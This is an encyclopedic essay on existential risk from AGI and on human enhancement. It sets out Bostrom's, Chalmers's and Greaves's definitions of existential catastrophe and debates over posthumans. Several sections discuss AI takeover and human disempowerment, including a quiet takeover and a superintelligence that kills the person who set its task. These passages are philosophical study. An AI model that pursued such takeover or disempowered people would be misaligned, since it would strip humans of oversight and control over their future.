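# Existential risk from artificial general intelligence and the fear that humans will lose their place in the world

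## The argument, and what existential risk means in it

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the risk that AI systems at least as capable as people will wipe out humanity or do it some equally permanent harm. An AGI is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. The worry about AGI is part of a wider worry about what will happen to humans once something on Earth is cleverer than they are. That could be a machine, or it could be people changed by human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. Enough enhancement could make some people so capable that the rest could not keep up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, had both possibilities in mind from the start.

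Most philosophers who define "existential catastrophe" do not equate it with human extinction, although that is the natural reading. On their definitions, a future in which the last human has died could still be a good one. The case for worrying about AGI is rather different depending on whether one accepts those definitions.

### Superintelligence, posthumans and uploads

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests that the gap would be at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. He also describes two lower levels, AI that is more intelligent than any human and AI of roughly human level. He separates the levels because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a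 machine that beats humans at every intellectual task can design a machine better than any that humans could have designed, including itself. The new machine can then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Enhancement starts with people. Taken far enough, it would produce posthumans, who would be modified humans or their descendants, with capacities far outside the human range. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" for a society of such beings, with much greater mental and physical powers and much longer lives, and he thinks present-day people might one day become posthuman.

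Uploading falls between enhancement and AI. It means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its mind as software, which is then called an upload. Chalmers describes a destructive method, in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In a gradual method, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron, take its place and move on to the next until no biological neurons remain. A nondestructive method would need far finer brain imaging than anyone expected soon when he wrote. An upload is a computer program derived from a human mind, so it is hard to say whether a world of uploads is a world of enhanced people or a world of AI. "Successor" is a useful word for any non-human being, enhanced or artificial, that inherits the position humans now hold.

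### The general argument

Different authors defend different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Humans hold their place in the world through their intelligence.
2. Technology may create beings that surpass humans in intelligence.
3. Such beings may leave humans no place, or none that humans could secure for themselves.
4. The loss would be permanent.
5. So preventing it matters greatly.

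Gorillas are the standard illustration of the argument. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* starts from the observation that human dominance rests on a few capabilities of the human brain that other animals lack. Although gorillas are far stronger than humans, their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people would depend in the same way on a machine that outclassed them. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, discussing the book on 13.7 Cosmos & Culture (2014), says that some people hunt gorillas illegally and others try to save them, so gorillas survive only as long as enough people wish them well.

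The gorilla analogy gives decent support to premises 1 and 3, because it shows that a less intelligent species can lose control of its fate without anyone intending to take it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes his fear in its simplest form as the evolutionary one that a smarter competitor will appear and outmatch humanity. But gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people would design the machines, or at least the first of them. Bostrom counts this as the one advantage on the human side, since "we get to make the first move". The analogy doesn't show how much that advantage is worth.

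Chalmers gives premise 2 the most careful treatment. In his version, there will be AI of human level, which will lead to AI that surpasses every human, which will in turn lead to superintelligence. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research, stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to make other intelligent beings. He also measures intelligence only by what a system does. This answers the objection that machines only imitate thought, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. His measure leaves open whether such a machine has experiences, which matters a good deal in deciding what counts as a catastrophe.

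Premise 3 does not require hostile machines. Chalmers argues that if a very powerful system valued scientific progress and were neutral about human existence, nobody could expect humans to survive in the long run. Even if the system valued humans, but only as it valued all conscious or intelligent life, he thinks their chances would be "at best unclear". One reply draws on Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being is also fully moral. If intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligence should be benign. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposite view, that a being of any intelligence can have any goals, though he is not certain. Premise 3 does not require certainty, because it claims only that successors *may* leave humans no place. To reject it, a Kantian would have to be confident about a question that philosophers have argued over for more than two centuries.

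The premise is weaker for systems built from humans by enhancement or uploading. Chalmers expects these systems to keep the basic values of the people they came from, including their faults, which are at least familiar.

Extinction is permanent, so premise 4 needs defending only for the case where humans survive but lose control. In that case, premise 1 applies again, because people could regain control only by outmanoeuvring something better at manoeuvring than they are. Gorillas have no prospect of taking control back from humans in this way. Permanence also prevents people from learning through repeated experience, which is how societies learned to handle floods, epidemics and car accidents, as Bostrom (2002) points out in *Existential Risks*.

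### Four outcomes for humans

Premise 3 is vague about what humans would lose. The loss need not be extinction, since gorillas still exist. Chalmers lists four options for humans in a world with AI more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Extinction needs no explanation. In isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side has moved into a virtual world. Chalmers thinks many people would dislike this because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. In inferiority, humans and machines share a world and interact, but humans are the lesser party. He doubts that this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run much faster, and he thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. He would much rather be a peer of the AI systems than their ward, even if they cared about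 human happiness above everything else.

The remaining option is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading first and then enhancing the upload. In the long run, he writes, people would "probably" have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the machines.

The gorillas' condition is inferiority with a risk of extinction. Disempowerment is a more general term for what they have lost. Applied to people, it means that humans lose the ability to steer their collective future, whether or not they survive. An AI takeover happens when AI systems that pursue their own goals, and that humans can no longer stop, disempower humanity. A takeover could end in extinction, isolation or inferiority. Humans in comfortable isolation might not feel disempowered, but they would be living on whatever terms the machines allowed.

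Surviving integration through uploading depends on two unsolved problems in philosophy: whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Some theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological. If they are right, a population that uploaded itself to keep up with the machines would go extinct, and the software left behind would go on behaving as if nothing had happened.

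Chalmers agrees with functionalists that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. He imagines a gradual upload in which each neuron is replaced by an artificial part that does exactly what the neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade along the way, or stay. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron or something smaller makes the difference between a full inner life and none. If it fades, there will be people with badly degraded experience who sincerely insist that nothing is wrong. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays. The argument assumes that a computer can copy what every relevant part of the brain does, and its conclusion depends on which of three odd results one finds least odd. It also leaves open whether a conscious upload would be the same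 person or somebody new.

Chalmers says openly that he ranks the four options mostly by human self-interest. He is much less committal on the moral question. He thinks the moral calculus could go either way between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species. That raises the question of whether the end of humans would be a catastrophe at all, which is why the definitions of existential risk matter.

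### How Bostrom and Ord define it

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. Permanent severe brain injury is personal and terminal, and genocide is local and terminal. A Nazi-style world empire that lasted for a decade would be global and horrible, but he classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Terminal outcomes include death and also permanent, drastic damage to future prospects, such as a life sentence in prison. Bostrom therefore defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

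A risk in this sense depends on what people know. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some probability that it would happen. AGI can likewise be an existential risk now even if it later turns out that nothing bad could have happened.

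The definition in *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013) is close to the earlier one, but the second half now reads "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The added word "desirable" makes explicit that applying the definition requires a view about which futures are good.

The 2002 paper also divides existential risks into four classes, with names partly borrowed from a poem by T. S. Eliot:

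- **Bangs.** Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
- **Crunches.** Human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks.** Some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bloom, Pace and colleagues, in *Existential risk*, the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the term, give the example of an upload with superhuman powers that imposes its own values on everyone else.
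- **Whimpers.** A posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, to a point where the things we value have disappeared or survive only in minute quantities.

If humans lived on for as long as the planet allows, unenhanced and unthreatened, but had lost the chance to become anything more, that would be a crunch, and so an existential catastrophe. The FAQ confirms that never developing advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity needs that technology to reach its full potential for creating value. This definition therefore fits awkwardly with the fear of losing our place to posthumans.

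Bostrom includes "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs. He imagines a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The calculator is intelligent and originated on Earth, so Earth-originating intelligence has not literally died out. The case still qualifies as an existential catastrophe if the machine's future would be worth so little that it amounts to a drastic loss of *desirable* potential, which is surely what Bostrom has in mind.

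In the FAQ, Bostrom writes that "humanity" does not mean "the biological species Homo sapiens". If humans evolved into another species, merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but it might be if the new beings had a quality of life "far inferior" to that of humans.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom, and that it must learn to protect its long-term potential over the next few centuries or will probably lose it. He gives a shorter definition of an existential risk, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way for that to happen, but not the only one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) notes that Ord uses "humanity"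 as shorthand for something like "Earth-originating intelligent life", rather than for humans alone, and she treats his definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent.

### Greaves's candidate definitions

Greaves, also at Oxford, considers the possible definitions one at a time, starting with the simplest, which defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species.

She finds two faults in it. The first is timing, because only premature extinction matters. Humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, and a species that lasted as long as physics permits would have suffered no catastrophe that anyone could have prevented. The second is the word "species". If our descendants changed so much that biologists classified them as a new species, that alone would be no cause for concern. Greaves adds that if genetically enhanced posthumans,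 AI or some mutated competitor replaced *Homo sapiens*, this too "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", as long as the replacements had the properties that made humans special.

The argument depends on what those properties are. Greaves gives two reasons why the extinction of humans would be worse than that of another species. Humans are highly sentient, with a greater capacity for well-being than most animals. They are also intelligent enough to have raised their numbers and living standards through technology, and they alone have any realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe. Neither property is tied to human DNA, so anything that had both could carry on what was valuable about the human future. In a footnote, she adds that even AI without sentience could take over without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good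 lives.

Greaves argues from an impartial point of view. She grants that there is also a partial one, with special concern for humans, but her argument does not address it. A parent whose child loses a place on the team to a better player does not feel that the better team makes up for it. Someone who thinks humans may care about humanity in that way can accept every step of the argument and still call replacement a catastrophe.

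Greaves's second candidate definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She specifies "Earth-originating" because it would not matter if people or their successors left the Earth for somewhere equally good, and because the survival of unrelated aliens would be no consolation. Greaves considers this the best definition in terms of extinction, but too narrow, because it leaves out catastrophes that people survive. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level for ever, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to keep the world under bad rule permanently. The definition would also miss an AI takeover that humans survived but that left them with no further say in anything.

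It is also controversial whether premature extinction would be very bad. If the goodness of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, it clearly would be. This is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which hold that what matters is how things go for particular people, or on views that give preventing suffering a strong priority over happiness. Greaves then assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as that or worse.

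The third candidate is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by comparing the actual future with one in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The problem is that this definition judges an event by its actual consequences. Helping somebody across the road, for example, slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. If one of those children became a permanent world dictator a century later, helping that person would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only a little strange, but she prefers a definition that judges an event by what one could expect from it at the time.

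The fourth candidate therefore replaces value with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V, p] - E[V, p_X]\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the future and $p$ is the set of probabilities that the present evidence supports. Those probabilities become $p_C$ if we suppose that $C$ happens, and $p_X$ if we suppose immediate, painless extinction. The left side is the loss from $C$, and the bracket on the right is everything there is to lose. $\alpha$ is whatever fraction of that total counts as large, and Greaves says either 90 or 50 per cent would do.

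Greaves illustrates a problem with the phrase "on the supposition that" by imagining a dictatorship that has taken over the world. People reasonably hope to overthrow it, but the rulers have AI technology that makes the regime permanent, and only an inner circle knows. One day everybody finds out. If we simply update our probabilities on the news, expected value collapses at that moment, and the *discovery* counts as the catastrophe. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened earlier, at the takeover. She gets this result by asking what the discovery would cause, an operation philosophers call counterfactual imaging, as opposed to conditioning. Finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery does little to lower expected value. A quiet AI takeover that humans noticed only years afterwards would have the same structure.

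She also considers using objective chances in place of evidence. On that approach, the chance that the regime would last was high from the day it took over, whatever anyone believed. She thinks this is defensible but awkward, because one must then say which level of description, from chemistry to social science, the chances come from.

The last definition, used by Bostrom and Ord, is loss of potential. If "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it, since almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown leaves the best possible future as good as before, yet it is plainly the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. Phil Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, makes a related objection to the word "permanent", because a collapse that crippled civilisation for a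 billion years would not qualify if civilisation then recovered. If "potential" means the expected value of the future provided that humanity acts as well as it can, the definition leaves out cases in which people worry that humanity will act badly. Greaves concludes that the only sensible meaning is expected value, and that it is clearer to say so.

Her preferred definition is a permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She suggests "permanent" to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people for a short time and the world then returns to normal. "Humanity" again means Earth-originating intelligent sentient life; only the first candidate definition was about *Homo sapiens* specifically.

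### The human-centred and value-centred readings

Torres had earlier illustrated this disagreement with two thought experiments. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, kinder and more intelligent species. Anyone who equates existential catastrophe with human extinction has to call this an existential catastrophe, which seems wrong. In the second, somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist. The upload copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent and exterminate humanity for religious reasons. They then colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and its potential is intact, at least as a believer in technological progress would measure it. By Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, which also seems wrong.

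The two cases distinguish two readings of the term. On the human-centred reading, the loss of humans, or of their control over their future, is itself the catastrophe. On the value-centred reading, the catastrophe is the loss of a valuable future, whoever would have lived in it. Torres tries to satisfy both by defining the threatened group as the present population and any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the desired answer in both cases, but mainly because it leaves open which future populations we care about, and Greaves and someone who mourns the species disagree about that.

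Some invented numbers show what the value-centred reading does with an AI takeover. Suppose people now expect humans to stay in charge, and let that future be worth 100. Let the immediate end of all intelligent life be worth 0. After a takeover, the successors have a 30 per cent chance of realising the same value that humans would have, and otherwise they realise none:

$$0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 0 = 30$$

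The takeover reduces expected value by 70. This is an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50 per cent, but narrowly falls short of one if $\alpha$ is 90 per cent, though the loss is still enormous. If the successors' chance rises to 95 per cent, the expected loss falls to 5 and the takeover is far from an existential catastrophe, although the humans lose as much as before. On the human-centred reading, the successors' chance does not affect whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe.

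If the takeover involves the murder of everyone alive, value-centred philosophers can still call it the worst crime in history. They deny only that the murder is what makes it *existential*, since they think most of the value at stake lies in the long future. Work on making AI friendly would also still be worthwhile if the outcome in the second thought experiment were not a catastrophe, contrary to what Torres suggests, because a 70 per cent chance that the successors realise nothing of value is a strong reason to work on their values.

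How the general argument gets from premise 4 to premise 5 depends on the reading. On the human-centred reading, humans losing their place for good is itself the disaster. The value-centred reading needs an extra premise, that the successors' future would probably be worth much less than the human one. The choice also matters in practice. Bostrom recommends maxipok in the FAQ, a rule of thumb by which altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. On the value-centred reading, an outcome with no humans in it could count as one.

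Voluntary enhancement is the hardest outcome to classify. If everybody chooses to become posthuman, nobody has taken control away from humans, but eventually there may be no humans left. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe on the human-centred reading depends on whether the enhanced people are still "us".

| Outcome | Human-centred reading | Value-centred reading |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out early and leave no successors | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, if the future would have been good |
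| Conscious successors replace humans | Catastrophe | Not in itself; depends on how good the successors' lives are |
| Unconscious successors replace humans | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, unless they create many other beings with good lives |
| Humans survive without control of their future | Catastrophe | Depends on what those in control do with the future |
| Everyone chooses enhancement | Disputed; a catastrophe only if the enhanced no longer count as human | Not in itself, and possibly a great gain |

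## Genetic and radical enhancement: the fear of a divided species

Some people would probably enhance themselves or their children first, because they were richer or keener, and others would follow late or never. Ordinary people like us would then share a world with more capable people who might push us aside. This could not happen if everybody became posthuman together, because no ordinary humans would be left. Three legal scholars at American universities expect fear and killing between the two groups, and want a treaty to prevent enhanced people from being born. The philosopher Nicholas Agar expects the enhanced to dominate the unenhanced, and also thinks that people who enhanced themselves far enough would lose much of what they now care about.

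### A treaty to preserve the species

Five years after the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) set out a draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to take all reasonable action, including criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in a heritable way. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and could not opt out of particular articles.

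The ban covers only heritable changes, whether or not they enhance anybody. A clinic that edited out a gene for a fatal childhood disease would break the law, but a company that sold adults a brain implant to double their intelligence would not. The treaty also lets each country decide whether scientists may clone embryos for research.

Annas and colleagues argue that heritable alteration concerns the whole species because human rights depend on membership of it. In their view, people have equal rights because they share a common humanity, so a technique that could produce a new species threatens the foundation of everyone's rights. They compare cloning and heritable alteration to crimes against humanity such as slavery and genocide, which merit universal condemnation because they affect the welfare of the entire species as well as their particular victims. They hold that no scientist or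 company has the moral right to redesign humans, any more than to design a lethal virus. They think the decision belongs to a body that represents everyone on the planet, and the only current candidate they can think of is the United Nations.

They also borrow the precautionary principle from the environmental movement. In their version, anyone who proposes a dangerous activity must show that it is more likely to help than to harm. They think only a ban can shift the burden of proof this way, because it forces proponents to change the law before they start. The ban has to be international, because scientists can move to another country. They allow that cloning could be justified if a disaster made all humans sterile, since it might then save the species from extinction.

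Annas and colleagues argue that cloning could lead to killing between two kinds of humans. They expect that once people can clone a child, they will try to alter the cell nucleus first, to get a "better" child instead of a copy. If this works, Annas and colleagues expect something like the future that the biologist Lee Silver describes, in which parents buy genetic advantages as they now buy early education, until society splits into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". They think the new kind will probably see the old kind as inferior, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and the old kind may see this coming and kill the new kind first. Annas and colleagues therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

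The pre-emptive strike is the cleverest part of the argument because it doesn't require the posthumans to be wicked. The unenhanced need only believe that the posthumans might attack them and that their own chances of winning will shrink with time. The posthumans, who would be few at first, could reason the same way. Two groups that both prefer peace can end up fighting because neither trusts the other not to strike first. But Annas and colleagues call the potential for genocide "predictable" without estimating the probability of any step towards it, and several of those steps look doubtful.

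### Whether there would be two species

In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, Kornienko (2025) asks whether parents who were free to edit their children's genomes could produce a new human species. Any two living people differ at about 3 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), or one in every 1,000, while a human and a Neanderthal differed at about three in every 1,000. Kornienko sets a lower threshold of two in 1,000 for a new species, but even this comes to 6 million differences, which she thinks parents seeking enhanced children would be very unlikely to reach. Despite their larger genetic difference, humans and Neanderthals could have fertile children together, and populations outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA as a result.

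Counting DNA letters is a crude test, since a few well-chosen changes could matter more than millions of random ones. Kornienko gives more weight to reproductive isolation, when something stops two groups from having children together. Distance can do this, but she guesses that it would take a thousand years even with genome editing. Mating preferences can work much faster. Some Galápagos finches became isolated within two generations because local birds would not mate with the larger-beaked hybrid young of immigrant birds. Enhanced people might likewise find everyone else unattractive, but Kornienko thinks some would probably still choose unenhanced partners unless a state stopped them.

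A laboratory could also create a reproductive barrier directly, for instance by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. No parent has a reason to want this, because the child would be infertile with nearly everybody. Parents would also want different things for their children, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, so enhanced people would not be a uniform group. Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian government with control over reproduction could produce a separate species.

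Kornienko's biological argument is persuasive, but the fear can remain even if no new species emerges. Annas and colleagues wrote "species or subspecies". People have also enslaved one another throughout history with no biological barrier between them. Kornienko acknowledges that racists have long imagined separate subspecies with no genetic basis, and that the public might see genetically enhanced people in the same way.

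Neanderthals are the best-known case of modern humans living alongside another kind of human, and their fate does not fit the treaty's scenario. Archaeologists have found no substantial evidence that modern humans killed them on a large scale. According to Kornienko, the research suggests that Neanderthals dwindled because they adapted less well to a changing climate, competed with modern humans for resources and partly merged with them. They still disappeared, which makes displacement look like a more realistic fear than war for unenhanced humans. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Kornienko quotes, seems to have had displacement in mind when he predicted that unimproved humans would presumably "die out, or become unimportant".

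### From difference to violence

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies to the passage about slavery and slaughter. He writes that some group might always decide that another is fit for slavery, but that modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent this, which work even though citizens already differ widely in strength, health and intelligence. He also expects differently enhanced people to form a continuum that overlaps with the unenhanced, so no obvious line would divide the population into two sides. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could, in principle, unite today to kill or enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but do not.

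The height example shows that a group can have the power to exterminate another without wanting to use it, but it is weaker evidence about groups that differ in intelligence. Tall people are no better than short people at running courts, armies and banks, so short people don't depend on tall people's goodwill for protection. Greater intelligence would help people run all of these institutions. If enhanced people came to run them, the unenhanced would depend for protection on the people they feared.

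Bostrom makes an exception for a being so radically enhanced that it could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. He argues that its creators would be obliged to make sure it had humane inclinations. He thinks this could become a real concern with superintelligent machines, perhaps within a few decades, and he distinguishes it from gradual improvements in human health and ability. His reply to Annas and colleagues is therefore strongest for enhancements that leave people near the present human range.

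Kornienko also doubts that enhanced people would organise against everybody else. Academic mathematicians reason far better than the average person and have plenty of opportunities to meet, yet neither they nor professional basketball players have started a supremacist movement. Supremacist movements today, she says, draw more on people with little money, education or status. But today's movements are a narrow sample. Slave-owning planters were rich and often well educated, and they had elaborate theories of their own superiority. They also profited from slavery, whereas mathematicians have nothing to gain from subjugating people who are worse at mathematics.

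Kornienko finds inequality the most realistic worry, though she doesn't think it justifies a ban. The richest 1 per cent of Americans already live about 12 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, without any genome editing, and new technologies usually get cheaper. Annas and colleagues had dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their figure, fewer than 10 per cent of people had contemporary medical care. Both sides could be right at different times, since editing might eventually reach everybody but still give the first families a generation's head start, and more intelligent people would be well placed to keep their lead.

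Kornienko adds that only a government ruthless enough to control all reproduction could create a new species, and that such a government would ignore a ban. That is a fair point about dictators, but Annas and colleagues were mostly worried about parents, clinics and markets, which a ban can restrain. Kornienko says heritable editing is now banned globally, and Chinese authorities prosecuted the scientist who created the first edited babies, born in 2018.

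### Whether rights depend on being human

The treaty's preamble also expresses concern for the altered children, whom others might treat unequally or deprive of their human rights. In *Genetic Enhancement: A Threat to Human Rights?* (2008), the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton argued that this appeal to human rights fails. Invoking human rights does not settle an ethical dispute by itself, she argued. A critic has to show that the technology would violate somebody's rights, and Fenton thinks Annas does not. If people mistreat an enhanced child, those people, not the technology, violate her rights, and the usual remedy is to stop them rather than prevent children like her from being born.

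James Hughes, a sociologist who defends enhancement, rejects the idea that rights come from species membership. In *Humanism for personhood*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he calls people who oppose going beyond the human condition "human-racists".

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by separating two meanings of dignity: moral status, which is the right to a basic level of respect, and worthiness or excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had warned that giving up the idea of a special human dignity would be perilous, and Bostrom takes him to fear that some people would lose status if new kinds of being gained it. Bostrom replies that status is not in fixed supply, and that Western societies extended it to men without property, to women and to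 non-white people without anyone else having to lose theirs.

These replies deal well with the claim that rights belong to humans by definition. They are weaker against a psychological version of it, that people respect one another's rights largely because they recognise one another as the same kind of creature. Bostrom's historical examples are all of humans who came to recognise other humans. Even if humans included posthumans, the unenhanced would also need posthumans to include them. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, is broadly sympathetic to enhancement but recommends going slowly. He thinks that if humans and posthumans did not feel spontaneous empathy for each other, cooperation could break down, perhaps into civil strife.

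### Agar's case for staying human

Agar defended parents' freedom to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, remarks on how far Agar seems to have stepped back from that position in *Humanity's End* (2010), but the later book opposes only radical enhancement. Agar (2010), in *Thoughts about our species' future*, defines this as adjusting human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Moderate enhancement stays within or close to what is now possible.

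Agar's benchmarks include Albert Einstein, the sprinter Usain Bolt and Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Gene therapy that made someone as fast as an elite athlete would be a moderate enhancement. Blackford says people could disagree about whether a drug that let a runner cover 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was radical, but not about technology that let people run like cheetahs. Agar accepts that the boundary is vague and bases his case on the clear examples, according to a review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

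Agar's case starts from what he calls species-relativism, the idea that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. He thinks radical enhancement would probably create beings of another species, for whom much of what humans care about would be worthless. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) and supplies a missing premise, that humans should promote or honour their own values. He also notes that much depends on the word "may". Agar uses the precautionary principle to move from a possible loss to a firm rejection of radical enhancement, which leaves its defenders to prove that the bad outcomes will not happen. Danaher objects that the principle is only a template until somebody specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence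 must be and what remedy follows.

Agar's favourite illustration is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn people into emotionless but contented "pod people". He thinks there is nothing objectively bad about being a pod person, but that it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even knowing they would feel fine afterwards. He takes the same view of posthumans. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) writes that being posthuman is not "objectively inferior", and neither is being a chimpanzee, but that it would be imprudent for him, with the values he has, to become either. He cares about Jane Austen's novels because of what he learns from them about human beings, and he does not accept the authority of a future, cleverer self who finds them trivial.

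One reply is that human values themselves favour enhancement. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Hughes and Bostrom (2007) each answered an earlier essay in which Agar made a similar argument. Agar had said that dogs' better sense of smell gives humans no reason to adopt dogs' values. Bostrom agrees that humans need not defer to a dog or to a posthuman, but he argues that people already want things they cannot fully have without posthuman capacities. Almost everyone would like to avoid cancer and dementia, and they do not stop wanting this at 70. He estimates that people would live about a thousand years if medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed the same.

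Another doubt is whether species matters to the argument at all. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has a reason to resist the change, although both she and her father are human. Davies argues that such a reason comes from how much a value means to the particular person, not from how typical it is of the species. Blackford agrees that Agar's argument depends little on species. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and predicts that radical enhancement would create barriers to breeding. Blackford expects these barriers to be mostly psychological. People who never aged might tend to marry among themselves, much as rich people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off completely.

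### The charge of circularity

Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, objects that Agar's case for staying human is circular. Agar argues that human experiences are valuable, but they are valuable to humans, so the argument seems to assume that we should go on judging things as humans, which is the point in question. Falao adds that our ancestors could have defended any of their earlier states in the same way. An ape-like ancestor, for example, could have used the same argument against becoming human.

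Agar could reply that people can only choose by the values they have now. That seems right, but it only shows that someone who values human life as it is has a reason to keep it. Davies suggests a better defence, based on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something better. Few people would drop a friend because a wittier one was available, since they care about that particular friend, with whom they have a history. If an enhanced person would lose interest in their unenhanced husband or wife, that is a non-circular reason against the enhancement.

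Cohen's kind of conservatism does allow people to give up something valuable for a large enough gain, and it has less force for those who do not much like their lives or relationships. It also does not apply to a child born into a posthuman society, who would have no human attachments to lose. Agar admits this to Danaher. He also says that if posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse, people should have them.

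A population could also reach radical enhancement in small steps. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) imagines a society that enhances itself moderately, gets used to the result and repeats the process over generations, until its members would look radically enhanced to us. Some of the enhancements would have to come before birth or in early childhood, to keep the change moderate for each individual, so nobody would lose touch with their own past. Agar answers that gradual change can still be bad, as dementia is. The comparison is not quite fair, because dementia takes away what the patient values, whereas each generation in Brennan's society keeps most of its values and passes them on.

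Even if enhancement came in small steps, the descendants of families that never enhanced would, after enough generations, face people as far beyond them as if the change had come overnight. The argument about losing human values gives individuals a reason not to enhance themselves, but it does not protect them from people who do. Agar's predictions about domination matter more for those who remain unenhanced.

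### Domination and "post-persons"

Agar compares the gap between posthumans and humans to that between humans and chimpanzees. Morality among humans depends partly on reciprocity, which would be hard to maintain across so wide a gap. In *Liberal Eugenics*, he used the term "Jeffersonian condition" for a situation in which one group is in a position to ride another "booted and spurred". He did not expect this to happen at the time, but in *Humanity's End*, as Bronstein reads it, he no longer thinks posthumans would be likely to protect human interests.

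Agar gives medical research as an example. People who expected to live vastly longer would lose more by dying in a trial, so they would have more reason to test their treatments on others. If a trial kills one volunteer in a hundred, someone who expects to live another 1,000 years loses an average of 10 years by taking part, while someone who expects another 50 loses six months. Similar arithmetic would favour testing risky drugs on old people today, but decent societies still insist on their consent. Agar's prediction therefore depends on posthumans believing that human consent does not count.

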